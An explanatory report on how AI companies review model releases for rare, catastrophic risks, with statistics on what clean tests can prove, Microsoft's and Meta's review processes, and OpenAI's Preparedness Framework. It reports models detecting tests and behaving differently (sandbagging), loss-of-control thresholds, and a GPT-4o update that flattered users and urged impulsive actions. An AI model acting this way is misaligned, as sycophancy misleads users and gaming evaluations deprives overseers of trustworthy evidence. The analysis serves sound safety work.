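# How frontier AI companies review releases for rare, catastrophic risks

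## What a release review decides, and why it can miss rare catastrophes

In a release review, an AI company decides whether people outside the company may use a new model, and on what conditions. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. These abilities can also help someone who wants to do harm. Reviewers therefore look for catastrophic risk, which is the possibility of very large and often irreversible harm, as well as ordinary failures such as false or abusive answers. Examples of catastrophic harm include a pathogen made with a model's help and a model that its developer can no longer control. Companies and legislatures set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic.

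Companies began voluntarily publishing written rules for these reviews in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing and releasing a model. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on it, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model with examples and rewards, alternating between training and tests. They then add filters, tools and an interface to make a usable system. Next, they deploy it internally, for use by the company's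 own staff and systems, or externally, to customers or the public. Internal deployment often begins before any public release. Developers continue to monitor and update the system after deployment, and in practice the steps overlap.

The policies that METR compared typically call for testing during training, before deployment and after deployment, not just in a single review right before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets separate tasks for three stages. During research, the developer contains the model in an isolated environment. During internal use, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and watches it closely. Once outsiders have access, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale.

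The earlier gates matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In August 2026, after a security incident and early signs that an upcoming model called Astra had very strong hacking abilities, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. Outsiders still see little of these earlier decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have become more open about external releases, but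 far less is known about how they decide on internal ones.

Most of the people who take part in a release review work for the developer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under NVIDIA's framework, a business unit leader signs off at the second-highest level of risk and an independent committee signs off at the highest.

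Outside evaluators have a growing role in release reviews. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. How independent such evaluators are depends on the terms they work under. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of a bad result. Outsiders also don't usually check the release decision itself, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

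After a review, a company can release the model under its ordinary monitoring or with added safeguards, such as filters, access limits and tighter security. Several companies added safeguards in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A company can also restrict or refuse release. The Korean company Naver's framework, for example, provides for opening a risky system only to authorised users, withholding it until further safety measures are in place, or not deploying it at all if the risk is high. Meta's framework goes further and provides for stopping development.

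Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has delayed a release or decided against it. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described a choice not to release the model, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay.

### What the reviewers weigh

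Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is ten deaths. This calculation follows the safety standards that Ziosi and colleagues survey, which treat risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "tail risk" for a low-probability risk that can have large consequences. Expected harm is hard to estimate reliably for such risks. If reviewers put the probability at 1 in 1,000 but the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 0.1 deaths rather than ten. An ordinary test may not distinguish between these two probabilities, yet the release decision could depend on which one is correct.

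Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that not all harms should be added into the same total. For most systems, they say, the remaining risk is acceptable past a certain level of reliability. But a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover cannot be tolerated even once, so reducing its probability further remains valuable.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month and a filter stops 99% of them, ten still get through. This estimate is only as accurate as the success rate assumed for the filter, and people who want the forbidden answer will look for wording that gets past the filter.

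Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. A model that explains how to pick a common lock adds almost no risk if the first page of a web search explains it too. The size of the marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A company that used its rivals' newest models as the baseline would find a smaller marginal risk. If every company did so at every release, each release could appear to add a negligible amount while the total risk kept rising.

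A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one at the ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

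### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a model has two harmful behaviours, one that occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations and another that occurs in 1 of 100 million. Reviewers run 10,000 test prompts that resemble real use and record every failure.

A team running this test should expect to see the first behaviour about ten times, with a roughly 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it altogether. The second behaviour has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at all. Almost every team would report the first problem, and perhaps fix it, but see no sign of the second.

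Once the company releases the model, people hold a billion conversations a day with it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures at that scale by multiplying the number of uses by the probability of failure per use, as measured in testing. This first approximation assumes that uses are independent and conditions stay fixed. It gives ten occurrences a day for the second behaviour. Whether that is tolerable depends on how harmful the behaviour is. A safety committee would hardly worry about ten rude replies a day, but it would worry about ten sets of working instructions for a weapon.

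How much, then, may reviewers conclude from a test with no failures? If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A clean run of 10,000 lowers the bound to 0.03%, but at a billion conversations a day, that rate would still mean 300,000 failures daily. To support a bound of 1 in 100 million, reviewers would need about 300 million clean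 trials. Kaur takes 100,000 as the largest feasible test in most of the paper's calculations. Reviewers might be able to run many more trials than that if the exchanges were short and automated, but they would not if each task took a model hours or a biologist had to grade the answers.

The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* depends partly on what reviewers had reason to believe before the test, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. A clean test also does not set a lower bound above zero. After 10,000 clean trials, rates of zero and 1 in 100 million are both still possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful outputs are rare, the standard exact method often returns a lower bound of zero and needs an extremely large sample to return anything else.

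The table gives the chance that a test misses a harm that is present. The first four rows are Kaur's figures, and the last applies the same formula to the rarer behaviour in the example.

| True rate of the harm | 520 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
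| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Safety tests are still useful, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to calling them worthless. For common harms, a clean result is strong evidence. If the question is whether a model fails 1% of the time or half as often, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The problem is confined to rare harms, where each clean trial provides very little evidence, and it is worse when those harms are also severe, because the worst harms call for the most evidence. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds. If the feared failure rate is 1 in 100, the regulator needs 915 clean trials to accept that the true rate is half that. The same standard takes about 92,000 trials for a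 feared rate of 1 in 10,000 and, by the same formula, more than 900 million for 1 in 100 million.

Instead of sampling, reviewers can look for the harm directly through red-teaming, in which experts or automated systems attack the model and change their approach as they learn. Kaur calculates that this can be more informative than sampling when the attack separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. If a campaign would draw out the harm from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative. To support such a claim, a company must try its campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability and publish how often it succeeded. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the result.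 Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a red team found nothing because the model is safe or because the attack was weak.

### When trials do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that they represent the conditions of use. Test sets often violate both assumptions. Writers tend to produce families of prompts from a modest number of templates, and a model that passes one prompt in a family is likely to pass the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one. The 10,000 prompts in the example would then count as roughly 2,900, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to about 0.1%. In an adaptive attack, where an expert shapes each probe by the last reply, a hundred probes count as a single trial.

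Unrepresentative test prompts are harder to correct. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test sets therefore differ from ordinary traffic, but they may still resemble real attackers' requests, as their designers intend. Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests to check them against. Either way, a clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of prompt tested, unless reviewers can show how that kind is linked to others.

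Even with perfect prompts, test results can be a poor guide to a model's behavior in deployment if the model has test awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this ability had become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Test awareness matters even if a model has no plan to deceive, because the model may simply behave more cautiously whenever a setting looks artificial.

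There are then two failure rates, one for conversations that the model treats as tests and one for the rest. Trials without failures put an upper bound on the first rate but don't constrain the second. In an extreme case, a model never misbehaves when it detects a test but misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 real conversations. Reviewers could run 300 million trials, see no failures and report a bound of 1 in 100 million. The true rate in use would be 100,000 times higher, which at a billion conversations a day is a million failures a day. Running more prompts of the same kind would only tighten the bound on the failure rate in detected tests. Kaur makes a related argument about combining tests. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy shapes every result, and combining many results cannot yield more information than the strategy allows.

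### Behaviour that is rare and events that have never happened

Reviewers could in principle estimate the frequency of a behaviour that appears only once in 100 million conversations. They would need either enough representative trials or a method that extrapolates from smaller tests.

No group has used a model to help make and spread a pathogen that killed millions, so such an attack has no observed frequency. For one to occur, someone must intend it, obtain materials, succeed at the laboratory work and escape detection, and most of that happens outside conversations with the model. Reviewers who read a billion exchanges could learn how often the model gives dangerous advice, but not how often that advice leads to an epidemic.

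The record of past safety offers little help. Suppose models of a certain kind have been in use for four years without a catastrophe, and treat each year as an independent trial. The exact version of the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 53% a year. Even this calculation gives the record too much weight, because the models and the people using them change from year to year. Ziosi and colleagues single out the loss of human control over an AI system as a risk that is hard to measure because there is no historical data. They observe that for severe, low-probability risks more generally, companies may have to fall back on structured expert judgment to estimate the probability of unprecedented events. The limits of this method in the field remain underexplored, they add.

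Companies use capability thresholds partly to get around this difficulty. A company cannot observe the catastrophe, but it can observe whether novices with access to the model complete laboratory steps that novices without it fail to complete. If the model has such an ability, it should show up in a large share of trials, so a test of ordinary size can find it. However, someone must still show how that ability could lead to a catastrophe, and Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how far capability tests can inform decisions about risk. They also find that companies often set their thresholds without a safety margin to cover weak tests, later improvements in the model or safeguards that fail.

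A threshold can take effect when a company merely cannot rule out that a model has reached it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August, based on several days of internal tests and the views of experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. It then extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. The company was judging what the model might be able to do, so it did not need to estimate how likely a catastrophic attack was.

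## Microsoft's sensitive-uses review and other responsible innovation processes

Several AI companies reviewed products for harm to users and others affected before they wrote capability thresholds. These reviews resemble responsible innovation, an approach from science policy in which researchers and companies consider the effects of a technology while they can still change it. *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) divides the approach into four parts. Anticipation means asking "what if" questions early, about merely possible outcomes as well as likely ones. Reflexivity means that innovators examine their own assumptions, including that their technology is beneficial. Inclusion brings the public and affected groups into the discussion. Responsiveness is the ability to change direction or stop in response to that discussion.

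### How Microsoft's review works

Microsoft builds AI models, rents out the tools to run them and sells finished products such as the Copilot assistant. Each product team completes an impact assessment of its system. If the system could cause certain serious harms, the team reports it to the company's Office of Responsible AI for a Sensitive Use review.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three triggers for a sensitive-uses review, and they apply to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The first is a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets health care first. The second is significant physical or psychological injury, which a faulty safety alarm in a factory could cause. The third is a restriction of human rights, for example if cameras in public spaces limit people's right to assemble.

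On Microsoft's public assessment form (2022), a team first describes the system's intended uses, including who will use it, for what and where. For each use, the team lists the people affected and the benefits and harms to each, and names any demographic groups that might get worse service or lose access to resources. It also rates the complexity of the task and the setting, and records how much people will check the output. The team then describes predictable failures and possible misuse, answers yes or no to each trigger, and lists the harms in a table with a proposed remedy for each. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

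A guide to the form, also from Microsoft (2022), uses the example of an imaginary system that predicts how long hospital patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The team brainstorms possible uses, "no matter how outlandish they seem at first", and considers that insurers might refuse to pay for stays longer than predicted. The team also notes that patients from low-income backgrounds may have left hospital early in the past because of the cost, so a system trained on their records could predict short stays for them even when they are very ill. It plans to compare predictions for this group with those for other patients and to reconsider the design if it finds a disparity. It judges every use on its list to be sensitive and submits the system for review.

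Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, which may describe an older arrangement, traces a face recognition case through review. An employee submits the case through a central intake tool. A Responsible AI Champ, who supports this work inside a business unit, gathers the facts and looks for guidance from similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on AI ethics. By the time of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a dedicated team of engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists advised on cases, with help from a wider panel that included human rights and privacy experts. A review ends with requirements for the product team that often go beyond the company's general rules.

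From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, or about nine a week, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Over 30% of the year's cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. A broader pre-release check covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same period, compared with just over 1,300 in 2024. The report's chapter on releases doesn't give figures for how long a review takes or how many end in refusal. Microsoft has said it declined to build some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The case counts mainly measure the volume of work, so outsiders can't use them to determine how often a review changed a release.

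Google set up a similar process after it published its AI Principles in June 2018, following staff protests over a military contract. That December, the company said it had completed more than 100 reviews. A responsible innovation team made the initial assessments, senior experts advised, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. The process led Google to hold back a general-purpose facial recognition service. Google's original principles also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, whereas Microsoft's triggers only lead to closer review. Google removed that list in February 2025.

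Some companies have also tried ethics boards with outside members. Google announced one in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after staff objected to one of the appointments. At Axon, which makes Taser weapons, nine members of the AI ethics board resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for armed drones despite the board's advice. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists whether a board's decisions bind the company as one of five basic design choices. Axon's board could only advise, so resigning was the strongest step its members could take.

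### Why the design suits frequent, local harms

Reviewing one product at a time lets a team find problems that testing the underlying model would probably miss. Copilot Health, a service in which people combine health questions with their medical records, went through a Sensitive Use review before its limited release in May 2026. The team worried that users might leave out an important detail. Someone who asks about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, and even a correct answer could then be of little use. Microsoft therefore designed the service to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it.

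The same holds when the model comes from another company. Microsoft built Copilot's voice feature on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Although the model went through OpenAI's own launch checks, Microsoft ran a separate Sensitive Use review of the feature. Microsoft's testers examined whether the product could imitate a real person's voice, and the product team then blocked any output that differed too much from the voices on offer.

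Many of these harms are common enough to measure. Microsoft reported in 2025 that Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes such as a speaker's personality or country of origin in 27% of test prompts. Telling the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. For Smart Impression, a tool that drafts summaries for radiologists, the team tracked errors such as findings that did not appear in the original report. It then ran a private preview with over 100 radiologists and 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged.

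Fixing a product after launch works if someone notices the problem in time and the company can still repair it. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in an audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. Microsoft also releases products in stages. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, was in limited release from late March 2026 until June, while the team collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked.

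Microsoft's review of its image generator MAI-Image-2 shows how the same habits could mislead reviewers about a rarer and worse harm. Staff looked through more than 2,000 generated images and found a very small number that might be harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Because these images turned up only sporadically, Microsoft attributed them to random variation rather than a predictable failure and rated the risk as low. That is sensible for ambiguous pictures, but even one catastrophic output would be alarming. If 2,000 representative images contained no example of a given harm, the rule of three would still only put an upper bound of 0.15% on its rate, or about 1 in 670.

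### One model release on the form

Suppose a company uses Microsoft's 2022 form to review a general-purpose model with 100 million users. The model gives unsafe advice in 1 of 1,000 health conversations, and about ten users a year die as a result. There is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that a group uses the model to make a pathogen that kills ten million people. The expected harm from each risk is about ten deaths a year.

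| Part of the form | Unsafe health advice | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Answering health questions | No entry, since no team designs for it |
| People affected | Patients, relatives, doctors | Society at large, with "malicious actors" as the cause |
| Predictable failures | Wrong or incomplete answers | No entry, since the model's answers are correct |
| Misuse | Relying on the model instead of a doctor | Seeking help with a pathogen |
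| Injury trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Summary table | Harm and proposed remedy | Harm and proposed remedy |

A team could leave the epidemic out of its review almost from the start. For a technology with many possible uses, the guide allows the team to list "one or a few examples", and a team that starts with office work and homework might never think of pathogens. The question about misuse is the main opportunity to add them. If nobody does so there, the later questions are unlikely to prompt anyone to consider them.

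If someone does write down the epidemic, it triggers a review, but the form then treats it much like the health advice. The trigger refers to injury to "an individual", and the answer is yes or no. The summary table has no column for the probability of a harm or the number of people it would affect. A capable reviewer would see the difference and could ask for special tests, but the form does not require this.

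Testing and monitoring are more useful for the unsafe health advice than for the epidemic. An ordinary-sized test should reveal the unsafe advice, and the team can then fix the problem, measure the rate again, and watch for complaints after launch. The team can also test whether a filter blocks questions about pathogens, but neither that test nor a first year without incidents would show how likely an epidemic is. A reviewer who relied on measured rates would therefore have plenty of evidence about the health advice and none about the epidemic, even though the expected harm is the same.

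Microsoft has since rewritten the standard behind this form, and it also reviews its most capable models under a separate framework. The 2022 version is still a useful example of what happens when a company relies on a product review alone. Other organisations have adopted the form. Callaghan Innovation's *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* is a completed copy for GovGPT, a New Zealand government chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. An agency in that position can judge how its chatbot answers the public, but it relies on OpenAI to have examined what the model can do.

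### Automated review at Meta

Companies that make thousands of releases a year have a strong reason to automate the first review decision. Microsoft employees now answer a few factual questions, and a system assigns them requirements based on their answers. Meta's plans went further. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Human reviewers previously had to approve such changes. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

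Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But according to the documents, it was also considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation, and an executive told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work.

Automation could make reviews of routine changes more consistent, and it leaves experts more time for hard cases. But automated sorting can miss rare harms. A questionnaire can identify only the risks its writers thought to ask about, and the product team answering it usually wants to launch. If a new feature makes a disaster slightly more likely in a way that no question covers, the system will class it as low-risk and no expert will look at it. Human reviewers might also miss it, but they can ask questions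 that aren't on the list.

### Tail events and failures of imagination

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that AI governance as a whole neglects rare, catastrophic risks. "Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that people fail to predict and then find easy to explain. Kolt argues that policymakers overlook these events partly because conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss anything that seems improbable or is hard to quantify. Companies have little incentive to make up for this, because they compete to release the most capable system and society bears most of the harm if something goes badly wrong.

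Kolt found that American and European proposals for AI rules paid too little attention to general-purpose systems, to misuse as the technology spreads, and to damage to social and political institutions. He wants regulators to make preventing large-scale harm an explicit goal and to use varied measures, so that if one fails, the others still work. He also wants them to choose measures that can be scaled up, keep trying new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

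Kolt wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and the final law places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. His point about incentives still applies to any review that a company runs voluntarily. But giving extra weight to the worst outcomes only helps with dangers that someone has already thought of. For example, several companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so reviewers know what to look for even if they can't say how likely an attack is.

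That problem is the subject of *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), by Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, two of whom worked at Microsoft Research. They read 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in the year it first required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work. Some authors stated flatly that no harm could follow. Others left the responsibility to users, or used the statement to promote their work. The three researchers argue that even extensive checklists may not solve this, because they tend to be general and can narrow people's idea of what counts as harm. The sample is small, and its authors were new to the exercise, so professional reviewers may do better. Microsoft's guide includes prompts meant to widen the search for harms, such as thinking like a hacker and imagining a very negative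 news story about the system.

Defenders of responsible innovation can fairly reply to Kolt that anticipation was part of the approach from the start, and that its advocates had already applied it to a technology with planetary effects. In 2011, a British project called SPICE planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The test was almost harmless, but its purpose was to learn whether a larger version could cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Stilgoe and his colleagues helped design a review that required the researchers to address the safety of the test, the possible consequences of the larger technology, and the views of the public. The panel wanted more work on the last two, and the funder postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled it the following year, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

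The SPICE panel could delay the test because important questions remained open, without anyone having to estimate the probability of a climate disaster. Similarly, a company can now add safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. But SPICE's funding was controlled by an independent funder that lost little by waiting. A product team that reviews its own release before a competitor's launch is in a much weaker position to act on an unanswered question.

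### Adding catastrophe to the scale

Another proposal is to add catastrophic harms to the ordinary impact assessment. Microsoft organises its work around the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. In 2022, while NIST was drafting that framework, Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke proposed additions in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that would have assessors look for factors that could lead to catastrophe, such as the same failure occurring at once across critical infrastructure, or a system with many dangerous uses beyond its intended one. The version NIST published in 2023 advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely where "catastrophic risks are present", but it does not set a probability at which that advice applies.

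The proposal would make assessors less likely to overlook a catastrophe, because they would have to answer questions about it. Its effect on decisions would depend on how they combine severity with likelihood. NIST's 2012 guide to assessing risks to information systems uses a table with five levels on each scale. An event with "very high" impact and "very low" likelihood is rated a "low" risk. The imagined epidemic would therefore rank below a moderately harmful fault that happens often, even if the epidemic's expected harm were far greater. Adding a level for catastrophe at the top of the impact scale would not help unless the table also changed, for instance so that any harm at that level went to senior reviewers regardless of its likelihood.

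Microsoft added a second process, the Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025. It covers advanced abilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and the company has since updated it to address loss of control. Models that Microsoft assesses as high or critical risk need further review and safeguards before deployment. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The second process gives catastrophic risks such as an epidemic their own review, but it also splits the work. The people who examine a model's dangerous abilities may not know every product that will use it, while a product team may assume that the frontier review has already covered the risks. Microsoft's rewritten standard is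 meant to close that gap by including the frontier requirements in the rules that product teams follow.

Microsoft no longer thinks internal review is enough for the most capable models. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing before such models are released. It also asks legislators to prepare for abilities too consequential for a private company to control alone.

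### What catastrophe-centred reviews leave out

Reviews that concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control can miss other harms. Boyarskaya and colleagues criticised researchers who counted only war or mass disaster as harm and so saw none in their own work. A model could fall below every capability threshold and still underestimate how long poor patients need to stay in hospital. A reviewer would have to think about those patients to find the error, even though the patients might never use the system themselves.

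Product reviews also deal with harms that build up through ordinary use. Microsoft's policy on sensitive interactions, for example, covers systems that remember users and hold open-ended conversations with them. It requires measures to keep the system from seeming human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. A company with millions of users could do a great deal of damage by handling these conversations badly, even if no single conversation would be a catastrophe.

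Reviewers can also consult the people at risk. Before releasing Copilot Health, Microsoft sought the views of people from different socio-economic backgrounds, and it has run workshops with teenagers on AI companions. Boyarskaya and colleagues insist on this kind of contact because imagining stakeholders is not the same as including them. Such consultation is harder to arrange for a review of biological weapons risks, because much of the evidence is too dangerous to share and almost anyone could be a victim.

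## Two OpenAI decisions: GPT-4o released, GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled

OpenAI reviews catastrophic risks under its Preparedness Framework and checks a model's everyday behaviour separately before launch. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, passed the behaviour checks even though it flattered users to a harmful degree. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in tests.

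### How the Preparedness Framework works

The framework's second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be still in force. In it, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to harm on that scale and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
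|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
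| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement excludes some dangers that matter a great deal for rare catastrophes. OpenAI places several of these in "research categories", which have no High or Critical level. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. If a model sandbags, reviewers should find a way around it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

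A review begins with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It uses the best tools available and tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. For a model above the threshold, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or call for stronger ones.

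OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The board has had the right to reverse decisions since the framework's first version in 2023, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Unless the board steps in, the executives responsible for the company's commercial success also decide how much risk is acceptable. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, which does the technical work, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

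OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI notes there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

The Preparedness Framework covers an update to an existing model only if the update has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that current safeguards don't address. A change to a chatbot's personality would rarely qualify. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the tracked categories in a new version of the framework, because the harms did not fit its definition of severe. That version was dated nine days before OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update.

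### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a failed review. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user instead of giving an honest or helpful answer. The updated GPT-4o flattered people and, in OpenAI's words, was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an OpenAI post preserved by the Longterm Wiki.

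The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

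Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

- Offline tests use fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- In spot checks, experienced staff spend a long time talking to the model. Some testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
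- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI reported no warning from them. It also had tests for deception, which it used mainly to track progress and not to stop a release. It reserved checks for catastrophic abilities for models that might be at the frontier.
- In a small A/B test, some users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The figures suggested that people liked the update.

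OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update, which had good scores, because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It launched the update, largely because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

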